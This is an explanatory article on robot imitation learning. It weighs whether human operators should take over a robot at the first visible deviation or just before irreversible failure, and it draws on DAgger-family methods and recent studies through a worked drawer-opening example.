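# Early versus late operator takeover in human-supervised robot learning

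## What a takeover is and what early and late mean

In human-supervised robot learning, a person watches a robot attempt a task and takes control when the attempt goes wrong. The person's actions are recorded as new examples for the next round of training. The robot acts under a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and the robot's joint readings into movements. A takeover, or intervention, is the moment the person takes control from the policy. The actions recorded while the person is in control are called the expert segment.

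Operators can be instructed to take over early or late. Under the early protocol, the operator takes over at the first visible deviation from the expected course. Under the late protocol, the operator lets the robot continue until just before failure becomes irreversible. The choice determines which situations end up in the training data, and it isn't obvious which protocol is better. No published study appears to have assigned human operators to the two protocols and trained robots on the data each group recorded. Most timing comparisons use simulated experts, which are programs that stand in for the human operator.

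### Copying, and why copies drift

To teach a robot arm to open a drawer by imitation learning, an operator first steers the arm through the task a few dozen times. The recordings of these runs are called demonstrations. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output, for each camera image, the action the operator took at that moment. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train a network to label photographs.

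A robot's next image depends on its last action, whereas mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how a robot's errors can compound as a result. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. The robot has T chances to slip, and each slip can put it somewhere no demonstration covers, where up to T steps may then go wrong. For example, opening a drawer for ten seconds at 20 actions a second takes 200 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would average 0.2 per attempt, while the compounding bound is 40.

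Familiar (in-distribution) states are situations like those in the demonstrations, and all others are unfamiliar. Ross and colleagues gave two examples from video games. In a kart-racing game, a person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned from those laps to steer using the screen image. Extra laps did not reduce its falls because they were nearly alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert (a planning program) always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, but the learned controller often got stuck against one.

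### From DAgger to a person with an override

Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with a policy trained on demonstrations. The policy then runs, makes mistakes, and reaches unfamiliar states. The expert supplies the right action for each state visited, and a new policy trains on these state-action pairs together with all the earlier data. Then the cycle repeats. With one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

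The theoretical guarantee also improves if an expert can recover quickly from a mistake, a condition that bears on when to take over. If a policy errs at rate ε in the states it visits itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can recover within a few steps, as with a gripper one centimetre off centre, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. In the worst case, such as a jammed drawer that ruins the rest of the attempt, u is as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears.

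DAgger suits a planning program better than a person. In its basic form, the human names actions that the robot never executes, which is like steering a car whose wheels don't respond. Variants that execute the expert's action on randomly chosen steps pass control back and forth, and people experience the result as lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger* (the initials stand for "human-gated"), let the person decide when control changes hands. Their procedure is the template for most of the systems in this field:

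1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Run it while a person watches.
3. When the person judges that the robot has entered an unsafe region, they take over and have sole control.
4. They guide the robot back to a safe and stable region and return control to the policy.
5. Add the actions from the person's stretch of control to the training data, retrain, and run again.

Formally, the person carries in their head a permitted set P of acceptable states. A gate g(x) equals 0 when the state x lies inside P and 1 when it lies outside, and the combined system acts by

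π(x) = g(x) · π_human(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_policy(o),

where o is the observation available to the policy, usually less than the person can see. Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles. Over the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road, against one collision and six departures for behaviour cloning and one of each for DAgger. They cautioned that so little driving proves little. They also warned that the method does not suit settings where people cannot spot danger and react quickly.

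The formula does not set the timing of a takeover, because P, the permitted set, depends on the operator's judgment. The early protocol keeps P small and close to the expected course, while the late protocol expands it to nearly every state from which the operator can still save the run.

### What goes into the record

HG-DAgger keeps the expert segments and discards the robot's own actions, so each segment it keeps begins when the operator takes over. If the gripper drifts left for two seconds before the operator steps in, HG-DAgger does not add those two seconds to the training set, either as an example to copy or as one to avoid.

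Other systems keep more of the data. In reinforcement learning, where the policy improves by pursuing a reward, it can also learn from the robot's failed attempts. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, store every step in one buffer and flag whether the human or the robot acted. They copy the human steps into a second buffer and draw equally from both. Sirius, an earlier system, gives separate weights to demonstrations, autonomous running, interventions, and the stretch just before each intervention, according to *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learning from human takeovers.

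A second filter removes the operator's failed takeovers. Li and colleagues logged 2,823 takeover attempts in simulation but accepted only 2,400 as recoveries, and they trained their behaviour-cloning policies only on accepted recoveries. Under such a rule, a takeover that comes too late to save the run provides no data for behaviour cloning.

### One failing run

Suppose the gripper approaches the drawer handle slightly off centre. The step numbers below are invented, at 20 steps a second.

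| Step | Mark | At the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | First deviation | The policy outputs the first action that bends the approach to the left |
| 60 | First visible sign | The gap between the gripper and the middle of the handle is wide enough for a person to notice |
| 130 | Last recoverable state | The fingers have closed on one end of the handle and the arm has begun to pull, but the operator could still let go and back out |
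| 150 | Failure | The drawer has twisted in its runners and jammed |

The first deviation is the hardest mark to locate, even on video. Li and colleagues' annotator marked an interval rather than a single frame, from the earliest frame at which the error may have begun to the frame by which it had certainly occurred. The interval was meant to span 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds. One person did all the annotation, so nobody knows how well two annotators would agree. Papers also define deviation differently. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of robots resuming disrupted tasks, counts a deviation only once earlier actions or contacts have disturbed progress and left the scene in an abnormal state. By that standard the drawer run probably deviates some time after step 40, because a slightly skewed approach has not yet disturbed anything.

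Operators see only the results of a policy's decisions, so the first visible sign of an error comes after the policy has made it. Many current policies also commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, so a bad motion may be partly over before anyone can recognise it.

The last recoverable state depends on who or what attempts the recovery. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of failure alarms, one policy had more than twice as many failed runs with any recoverable state when a scripted routine attempted the recovery as when the policy simply continued. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses the name "point of no return" for a related limit, found by restarting failed runs from saved states and letting the same policy try again. This limit marks when the robot can no longer recover on its own, and a skilled operator may have a good deal longer. A situation can also become unrecoverable before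 it looks dangerous. Kelly and colleagues noted that a car can still be on open road when a collision has already become inevitable.

A failure may be an event, like the jam, or just a missed deadline. Li and colleagues counted a run as failed if the robot had not finished within one and a half times the average length of a demonstration. Under that rule, a robot that stalls in front of the drawer for too long fails even if it breaks nothing.

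An operator on the early protocol acts just after step 60, allowing for reaction time. They cannot act at step 40 because there is nothing to see. In their expert segment, the gripper moves a centimetre to the right, closes on the handle, and pulls. An operator on the late protocol aims to act shortly before step 130 and has to guess when that is while the robot is still moving. Their segment starts with the gripper opening its fingers and backing away. About three and a half seconds separate the two, and a takeover in that interval is neither clearly early nor clearly late. Real takeovers are spread across the interval, and researchers can use it as a reference for timing them. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which timed takeovers relative to a predefined failure point, novices stepped in earlier than more experienced users.

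### Takeovers before anything has gone wrong

An operator can also step in before step 40. This differs from following the early protocol, but the labels in published work make the two easy to confuse.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that drew the robot's planned path in the air, 1.5 seconds ahead, and updated it every half second. Operators in the "proactive" condition took over when the plan looked wrong. Those in the "reactive" condition had no preview and took over when an error occurred or seemed likely. The study is the nearest thing to a human experiment on timing because it used real people and real robots, but it compares takeovers before an error with takeovers around the time of one, and doesn't include the late protocol.

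Its headline result also doesn't isolate the effect of takeover timing. Average success with one type of policy was 70.3% for proactive takeovers and 44.0% for reactive ones, but the two groups of policies also learned by different methods. When both groups used behaviour cloning, success after proactive and reactive collection was 56% and 56% at picking up a banana, 40% and 48% at folding a towel, 28% and 24% at a cooking task, and 36% and 20% at putting a lemon in a drawer. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the gap in the cooking task is a single trial. Jiang and colleagues concluded that proactive collection alone gave no consistent advantage under cloning.

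*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which software decides when to call for help, defines the terms differently again. A takeover is unnecessarily early if the expert segment opens with a long stretch that the policy already performs reliably, and late if it begins only after the robot has left its intended course. By this definition, any takeover after step 40 on the drawer timeline is late, including a prompt response at step 60. In one of the paper's drawer tasks, with a simulated expert, success after retraining was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. The low figure is a reason not to take over needlessly, but it is weak evidence against stepping in at the first visible sign of trouble, because an operator who takes over at the very start has seen no sign.

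### A scale for lateness

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) comes closest to an operational definition of early and late. In its model, the operator privately assigns a cost to each of the robot's actions, adds up the costs over a recent window, and takes over when the total passes a threshold, α. With a window of 30 steps, a takeover at step 35 reflects errors made since step 5. An attentive operator has a lower α than a distracted one.

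We cannot observe an operator's α directly, so Zhu and colleagues asked people to rate their own takeovers as they supervised simulated cars on a highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. After each takeover, they rated its lateness on a four-level scale.

| Level | State of the run at takeover | Rough equivalent at the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as slowing slightly or straying a little | The gripper is a centimetre left of centre |
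| 2 | A serious mistake: a crash will follow within 10 steps, or the robot has slowed badly or passed up a clear chance to finish | The fingers are about to close on the end of the handle |
| 3 | A critical state that will end the run unless someone acts at once | The arm is pulling and the drawer is about to twist |
| 4 | The crash has happened, or the expert took control but could not prevent it | The drawer has jammed |

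Level 1 corresponds well to the early protocol and level 3 to the late one. The late protocol produces level 4 when the operator misjudges.

The fit isn't perfect, because the scale measures how bad things have become, not how long the operator waited. If a car swerves without warning, an operator who reacts instantly still records a 3. Level 2 also covers missed opportunities, which may never lead to anything irreversible. Zhu and colleagues gave their operators a target level as guidance and recorded the level each operator reported afterwards. The two could differ because some operators failed to react in time and others waited to see whether the car would recover by itself. The target also rose as the policy improved, so late takeovers came disproportionately from better policies. Comparing the human data by level would therefore require separating the effect of lateness from that of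 policy quality. For their own comparison of delays, which favoured prompt takeovers, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated expert instead.

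## The case for taking over at the first deviation

An operator who takes over too late may teach the policy the wrong correction. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a car veering off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes the wheel just before impact, the recorded actions show how to avoid hitting a tree but not how to avoid veering off, because the car had already veered when the recording began. The policy will probably veer again, and operators will have to keep rescuing it until one of them takes over early enough to show the small steering correction it needed.

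### Avoidance and rescue

The same applies to the off-centre drawer run. Segments recorded after a late takeover give the policy examples of what to do once its fingers are on the wrong part of the handle, but add little about how to approach the handle.

Zhao and colleagues, who developed TimelyDAgger, describe a real robot plugging a cable into a board. When the expert took over late, they had to realign the connector and retry the insertion, so part of the recording showed them undoing the error. Policies trained on these takeovers succeeded less often than policies trained on takeovers that the software requested. The success rates come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials per method, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

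A robot trained on recovery motions may also perform them when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted 214 unnecessary recovery motions in 120 successful runs by policies cloned from reactive takeovers, and 21 in 120 successful runs by policies cloned from proactive ones. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in most of the paired comparisons, so the difference probably comes from what the corrections contained. But the proactive takeovers came before any error. A takeover at the first visible deviation would still include a short recovery, so it might not reduce the count as much.

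Acting early also doesn't guarantee that a policy learns avoidance. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proved that a policy can copy an expert's recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at staying in the acceptable region. The proof applies to prompt takeovers, since it assumes the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves that region. To teach avoidance, early takeover relies on the policy generalising from nearby states. Moving right from a centimetre off centre is much like moving right from two millimetres off, so a network that learns one may well learn the other. A late correction such as letting go of the handle doesn't help the policy learn the approach in this way.

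Some rescue data still seems worth having, because a robot will sometimes get into serious trouble despite early takeovers and need to know how to get out. Jiang and colleagues also cloned policies from a mixture of two proactive and three reactive episodes. These policies succeeded in 60% of trials with the banana, 52% with the towel, 36% at the cooking task and 60% with the lemon, beating either kind of data alone on every task. The margin was one trial out of 25 for the banana and six for the lemon.

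Training may be able to cover dangerous states without the robot visiting them. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) predict where the robot would have gone if it had repeated its rejected action for several more steps. They assume the human would have made the same correction in each predicted state, and train on those states as well. Predicting further ahead covers more dangerous states, but it also makes the human's correction more likely to be wrong for them.

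### Small errors and familiar states

Early corrections are also smaller. Suppose the gripper is 2 mm off centre and the offset grows by 10% per step. It reaches about 5 mm after 10 steps and 13 mm after 20 steps (one second at the drawer robot's speed). If the original demonstrations strayed up to 5 mm from the centre line, an operator who takes over at step 10 starts at the edge of the range the demonstrations covered, and one who takes over at step 20 starts well outside it.

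The state from which the operator takes over affects how much the policy has to learn. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an operator who continues the task from an unfamiliar state demonstrates an entirely new behaviour, which the policy must learn from limited data. Near a familiar state, the existing demonstrations already support most of what the operator does. The paper uses this argument to justify driving the robot back to a familiar state before continuing. An operator can also do this after a late takeover, but an early one leaves less distance to cover.

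People may also give worse guidance when the robot is in an unusual state. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) compared ordinary demonstrations with after-the-fact labelling of the states a robot reached by itself. When the robot drove itself, it kept returning to regions that were harder to learn, and the human labels there could be highly inconsistent. An operator with full control may do better than these people, who only labelled actions.

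The 10% growth rate is invented, but there is a theoretical reason to expect errors to grow. The compounding bound from Ross and colleagues rises with the square of the task's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the growth can be exponential when actions are continuous quantities, such as gripper positions, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two possible systems that can't be distinguished using the demonstrations. A response that steadies one system destabilises the other, so the policy's corrections can increase the error. In the paper's simulation, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

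This is a worst case, and it applies to policies that compute each action as a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less with diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise, and less still when the policy committed to several actions at a time. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the last two remedies. Many current robots already commit to several actions at a time, so their errors may grow more slowly than the example suggests.

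Errors can also shrink. If the same 2 mm offset falls by 10% per step, it is 0.7 mm after 10 steps and the robot needs no help. An operator who sees a 2 mm offset can't tell whether it will grow or shrink without watching for a few more steps. The argument from error growth is therefore strongest for tasks where the policy rarely corrects itself, and operators can only learn which tasks those are by sometimes letting the robot continue.

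### Which action was to blame

A prompt takeover also makes it easier to find the mistake. In the drawer run, the first bad action comes at step 40. If the operator takes over at step 65, the mistake is among the last 25 actions, but if they wait until step 125, it is among the last 85, many of which were reasonable given where the gripper already was. This matters for any method that learns from the robot's actions, though not for HG-DAgger, which discards them.

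Spencer and colleagues built such a method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). It assumes that an action was good enough if the operator let it pass, and that the last few actions before a takeover were not. EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. After each run, the algorithm sorts the actions into three groups and adjusts Q to satisfy a condition for each, where B is a fixed cutoff.

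| Actions | Label | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's actions well before a takeover, or in a run without one | Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| The robot's last few actions before a takeover | Bad | Q(s, a) > B |
| The expert's actions | To be copied | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

The policy then runs again with the updated costs, and the algorithm adds the new labels to the old ones. In theory, the first two conditions are enough for the robot to learn to stay in the acceptable region. An operator with only an emergency stop button could therefore train it, which makes the timing of the takeover part of the training data.

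Spencer and colleagues tried EIL on a one-tenth-scale car with a human supervisor. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, to match how far ahead the car planned. EIL learned to avoid collisions on a sharp right turn after 311 expert samples. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but its policy weaved jerkily along the track. It scored 0.0217 on their measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. They attributed the weaving to a training set of mostly abrupt recoveries.

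### What delay does to the labels

EIL assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region. If the expert instead takes over late, at step 125 of the drawer run, EIL's 15-step window labels steps 110 to 124 "bad" and everything before them "good enough", including the mistake at step 40 and the whole drift that followed. The robot learns that drifting left is fine. Widening the window to 85 steps would catch the mistake, but it would also label many sensible actions "bad". After a prompt takeover at step 65, the 85-step window would label the entire approach "bad".

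Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when people supervised their simulated cars, often with a delay. Results were poor both when they labelled everything outside a 5-step window as good and when they labelled everything inside a 30-step window as bad. They settled on labelling as good only the states more than 30 steps before a takeover. Even so, on the highway the EIL policy crashed or left the road in every run, after travelling about a quarter as far as HG-DAgger's policy. Zhu and colleagues blamed a cost function that had come to rate risky states too favourably.

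The differences were smaller on the other two driving tasks. At the roundabout, 30% of EIL's runs ended in a crash or similar violation, against 36% for HG-DAgger, and the two were nearly equal at the intersection. None of these driving tests included a matching set of prompt takeovers, so they can't show how much of the highway failure was due to delay.

Developers of other systems have dealt with the uncertainty by discounting or discarding data. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that gives less weight to the robot's actions just before a takeover. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a failure detector for a sandwich-making robot and calls the takeover signal a "lagging" indicator. The detector's "bad" label starts 1.5 seconds before the takeover, and the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before it is left out as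 ambiguous. In the drawer run, a takeover at step 65 comes 1.25 seconds after the mistake, which is correctly labeled bad, but a takeover at step 125 comes 4.25 seconds after the mistake, which is then excluded from the detector's training data.

Training can still use the robot's actions when the operator takes over late. Zhu and colleagues' own method uses the operators' lateness ratings to compare whole stretches of driving, without deciding in advance which action was at fault. Its highway policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 58% when they replaced those ratings with the target levels. Data from late takeovers can therefore be useful if the operator reports the delay accurately, but prompt takeovers largely avoid this extra work.

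Another option is to assign no blame to the robot's actions before the takeover. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) warns that crediting a rescued run's success to every step would reinforce the mistakes that led to the rescue. It therefore applies the final outcome only to the robot's actions after the operator hands back control. The earlier actions can't be mislabeled because of when the operator took over, but the robot also gets no outcome signal from its mistake.

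### False alarms and interrupted recoveries

An operator who steps in at the first visible sign of trouble will interrupt some runs that would have gone well. Suppose the gripper visibly wobbles in 100 runs and the policy would have corrected itself in 70 of them. An early operator records 100 expert segments, while a late operator records at most 30. The other 70 take up the operator's time and largely show the robot things it could already do. Zhao and colleagues' software checks for this by comparing the expert's first actions with what the policy would have done. If the two agree, and the expert didn't have to reverse the robot's last motion, the software waits longer before requesting help again.

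Spencer and colleagues' own simulation supports the objection. They varied how readily a simulated expert took over and found that an intermediate setting worked best. An overly eager expert kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from and used more expert samples, while an overly passive one gave too little feedback. They concluded that less intervention is better if the expert can be patient. However, their most passive expert almost never took over, so it poorly represents the late protocol, in which the operator still attempts a rescue every time.

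Human corrections are also less reliable than a simulated expert's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference function that estimated each action's long-run value. Some people may have taken over needlessly and others may have steered badly, but the comparison can't separate the two. They also tended to step in only after progress had stalled, and an operator who reacted to every small deviation might find even less to improve.

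Operators also can't tell afterwards whether a takeover was needed, because nobody sees what the robot would have done next. EIL labels the robot's last actions before the takeover as bad, even if it was halfway through a good recovery. Some of Zhu and colleagues' operators held back. Waiting gives the robot a chance to recover, but the rescue comes later if it doesn't.

### One paper, two instructions

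Published instructions to operators are often too vague to classify as early or late. In the abstract of *RaC*, operators take over "when failure appears imminent", which is the late protocol, but in the introduction they take over as soon as the robot "begins to deviate from the expected course", which is the early one. In an example from the box-packing task, the operator steps in after the robot has failed to scoop up a burger. Hu and colleagues were mainly studying what operators should do after taking over, so they may not have needed a precise rule. Without one, however, nobody can attribute their strong results to early or late timing.

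Sirius has a similar ambiguity. Liu and colleagues describe an operator who intervenes when the robot has behaved suboptimally or is about to, yet they justify discounting the preceding actions by saying the operator believes the robot is about to fail. A slightly crooked approach to the drawer is already suboptimal at step 60, but failure isn't close until about step 130. Anyone repeating either study would have to decide when to take over during those three and a half seconds.

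## The case for waiting until failure is close

Once the robot works without an operator, nobody will stop it at step 65. Training on early takeovers should make off-centre approaches rarer, but the fingers will still sometimes close on the end of the handle, perhaps because the gripper slipped or something blocked the camera. The policy then has to act in a state for which it has no expert data, because operators who always take over early never let the robot get that far.

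### The states each protocol leaves out

The table lists states from the drawer run and shows whether each protocol supplies expert actions for them, assuming the operator keeps control until the drawer is open.

| State | Early protocol | Late protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper a centimetre left of centre, still approaching | Yes: move right | No |
| Fingers about to close on the end of the handle | No | No |
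| Fingers closed on the end of the handle, arm starting to pull | No | Yes: let go and back away |
| Gripper in front of the handle again after a bad grasp | No | Yes: approach again |
| Gripper centred, drawer opening | Yes | Yes |
| Drawer jammed | No | No |

Recording more runs doesn't fill the early protocol's gap, because even a thousand early takeovers would only give examples of moving right, not of letting go of a bad grasp. The late protocol gives no corrections for the drift that leads to the bad grasp, but the original demonstrations come close to covering it. They contain dozens of approaches to the handle, some slightly off centre. They probably contain no recoveries from a bad grasp, since a competent operator rarely grabs the wrong end of a handle.

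Let d be the share of runs in which the robot makes a bad grasp, and r the share of those bad grasps from which it recovers by itself. If nothing else goes wrong, the failure rate is d(1 − r). Data from early takeovers mainly lowers d, and data from late takeovers mainly raises r. If early takeovers cut d from 30% to 10% but leave r at zero, the robot fails in 10% of runs. If it also learned to recover from 60% of bad grasps, it would fail in 4%.

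These numbers are invented, but r can be zero in practice. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes, using 50 successful demonstrations per task. The policies completed 37.5% of runs from the normal start and none of the 80 runs that began from a failed position. Adding 300 recordings of people doing each task successfully with their own hands still produced no successes from failed positions. When 50 robot demonstrations of recovery were added instead, the policies completed 52.5% of runs from failed positions and 56.3% from the normal start. Some of the gain may come from doubling the amount of robot data, because the study did not train a policy on 100 ordinary robot demonstrations for comparison.

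Their operators staged the failures by hand, so rescue data doesn't have to come from late takeovers. However, operators can only stage failures they think of, while a late takeover starts from a failure the policy produced. Hu and colleagues considered staging failures for *RaC* and judged takeovers from a running policy more effective.

A policy that usually succeeds from normal starts may still need this data. *RoboRecover* tested six policies on LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks. All six finished at least 85% of runs from the normal start, but the best finished only 64.4% of runs that began off course. Another fell from 98.8% to 48.0%.

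### Letting the robot try

Waiting also shows whether the robot needed help. Of the 100 wobbling runs in the earlier example, only 30 needed it. By the time the arm is pulling on the wrong end of the handle, failure is close to certain. The annotators for *RoboRecover* used the same logic when choosing off-course states from recorded runs. They dropped a deviation if the policy's later actions restored normal progress.

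Besides saving effort, waiting produces a more reliable record of where the policy is weak. This matters if developers use takeovers to decide what the robot should practise next or to train a failure detector.

This argument supports waiting only until it is clear that the robot won't recover, which may be well before the last recoverable state. On RoboTwin, another simulated suite, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the off-course states drawn from their own failures, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of them. The low figures partly reflect the benchmark's selection of moments that had led to failure. Even so, the other policies' success shows that many of these states were still recoverable. *Learning from Failure* (2026), a study of robots that learn corrections from human videos, similarly reports that the original policy typically reproduced the failure when it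 ran again from a failed state.

Suppose the drawer robot usually corrects a wobble by step 80 or not at all. An operator who waits until step 80 avoids nearly all the needless takeovers. Waiting another 45 steps avoids few more, and the only reason to do it is to record the operator's rescue.

### The cost of switching control

Each takeover also costs time before the operator has moved anything. They have to stop what they were doing, get hold of the controls and work out what the robot is up to. Two systems from 2021 made this cost explicit. In the first, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, defined the burden on the human as

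B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of times control changes hands, D is the number of actions the human performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Every takeover involves two switches, one at each end. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 against 40 for the same amount of expert data.

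To apply the formula to the 100 wobbling runs, suppose an early correction takes 20 actions and a late rescue takes 80. The early operator takes over 100 times, for a total of 200L + 2,000 actions, while the late operator takes over 30 times, for a total of 60L + 2,400. The totals are equal when L is about 3 actions, or 0.15 seconds at the drawer robot's speed, and waiting has the lower total when switching takes longer than that.

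That advantage depends on the 70 runs in which the robot corrects itself. If all 100 wobbles led to failure, both operators would take over 100 times, and the late operator would have more work each time. The formula also leaves out the time spent watching and resetting the scene when a rescue fails.

L is small for someone who is already watching one robot with a hand on the controls, and large for someone who has to walk across a room. Switching can also disturb the robot itself. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can cause abrupt jumps in the robot's gestures and worse performance afterwards. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with a motorised control arm that follows the robot's movements while the policy runs, so the two are already aligned when the operator takes over.

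LazyDAgger reduces switches between robot and expert mostly by making takeovers longer. It predicts how far the robot's next action would differ from the expert's and hands control to the expert when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. The expert then keeps control until the actual difference falls below a second, usually lower threshold. An earlier system, SafeDAgger, used the same threshold in both directions and often handed control back too soon. In simulations of three walking and running robots, with a program as the expert, LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. When a person helped a real robot smooth and fold fabric, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches over ten trials and succeeded in eight, while SafeDAgger needed 53 and succeeded in two.

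Hoque and colleagues also varied the threshold for requesting help. A very low setting sharply increased switching, while a high one could hurt performance because the robot asked too rarely. This supports the case against intervening too readily, but also suggests that an operator can wait too long. However, the threshold is based on disagreement with the expert, not closeness to failure.

The second system, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), adds an estimate of risk. The robot requests help in states unlike its training data and in states where it is unlikely to finish the task. Unfamiliarity is estimated from the disagreement among several copies of the policy. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance of success, in which later successes count for less. The user sets how often the robot may request help, such as on 1% of steps, and the software chooses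 its thresholds to match.

On a simulated task of threading a ring over a post, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the human chose when to take over. ThriftyDAgger used fewer takeovers per successful training run (0.88 against 1.49) but more than twice as many human actions (43.6 against 20.3). Its higher success rate may therefore come from more expert data.

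In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 takeovers while playing a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots instead of playing the game, and they completed an average of 5.1 tasks with 10.6 takeovers. The result is good evidence for fewer takeovers when one person supervises several robots, but weaker evidence for late takeovers, because ThriftyDAgger can request help in an unfamiliar state long before anything has gone wrong.

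### Takeovers compared with ordinary demonstrations

Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, tested whether recording takeovers is a better use of an operator's time than recording more full demonstrations. Their robot scooped rice from one bowl into another. The operator pressed the trigger on a virtual-reality controller when they saw the robot enter or approach an undesirable state, such as being about to spill rice. They then steered the robot until it was in a good state again and released the trigger to hand back control.

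The system recorded everything the operator did while in control, along with the camera images and robot poses from just before the takeover. After 20 takeovers, Ingelhag and colleagues retrained the policy, then collected 20 more takeovers with the new version. They compared the resulting policies with others trained on the same number of recordings, all of them full demonstrations.

| Training data | Total recording time | Average rice moved in 45 seconds |
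|---|---|---|
| 40 full demonstrations | 574 s | 19.8 g |
| 20 full demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 378 s | 35.4 g |
| 60 full demonstrations | 869 s | 41.0 g |
| 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 466 s | 49.2 g |

The takeovers averaged just under five seconds, about a third as long as a full demonstration. The policies trained on them moved more rice on average in both comparisons, despite having far less data. Each average comes from ten trials. The 15.6 g gap in the first comparison is probably real, but the 8.2 g gap in the second is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be luck. Ingelhag and colleagues also report gains on two other tasks, one with rigid objects and one with deformable ones.

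Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with operators who took over when the policy failed. On an industrial picking task, training on 36 recordings that included takeovers gave 77.7% success, against 66.7% for 36 full demonstrations. On a part-transport task with 20 recordings, the figures were 91.7% and 58.3%. The operators also controlled the robot for fewer steps in total.

Both experiments compare targeted data with ordinary data. Neither included a second group of operators who took over at the first wobble, so they don't test late takeovers against early ones. Recordings from early takeovers would also be short and aimed at the policy's mistakes, so they might have worked just as well. It is also unclear how late the rice-scooping takeovers were, because "approaching an undesirable state" could describe a spoon that has just begun to tilt or one that is about to tip.

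### What late segments miss

The main objection to waiting, as in the example of the car and the tree, is that the recording may begin too late to teach avoidance. In the late drawer segment, the operator lets go, backs away and approaches the handle again, so the data include at least one good approach. But if the operator backs away to a point straight in front of the handle, the new approach still doesn't show how to correct a leftward drift. If the operator hands back control as soon as the fingers are free, the segment doesn't include a new approach at all.

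Simulations by Zhao and colleagues for TimelyDAgger suggest that this can cancel the benefit of targeting. In place of a human operator, they used a program that took over when a preset failure rule was met. With the same number of expert actions, policies trained on these takeovers did worse than policies trained on full demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and model. This seems to conflict with the rice-scooping result, possibly because the operator there often acted before the spill, while the program took over only after a sign of failure and then had to use actions on repairs.

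Late segments also contain awkward rescues that a good policy should seldom need. If the drawer robot makes a bad grasp in 1% of runs, a rescue that works 60% of the time prevents only six failures in a thousand runs. But training on that rescue may make the policy back away from handles it has grasped well, like the robots that performed unnecessary recovery motions after training on reactive takeovers. To guard against this, Ge and colleagues' full system estimates whether the robot needs to recover and uses what it has learned from human recoveries only when recovery is needed. When they applied that learning all the time, success from the normal start fell from 80% to 70%.

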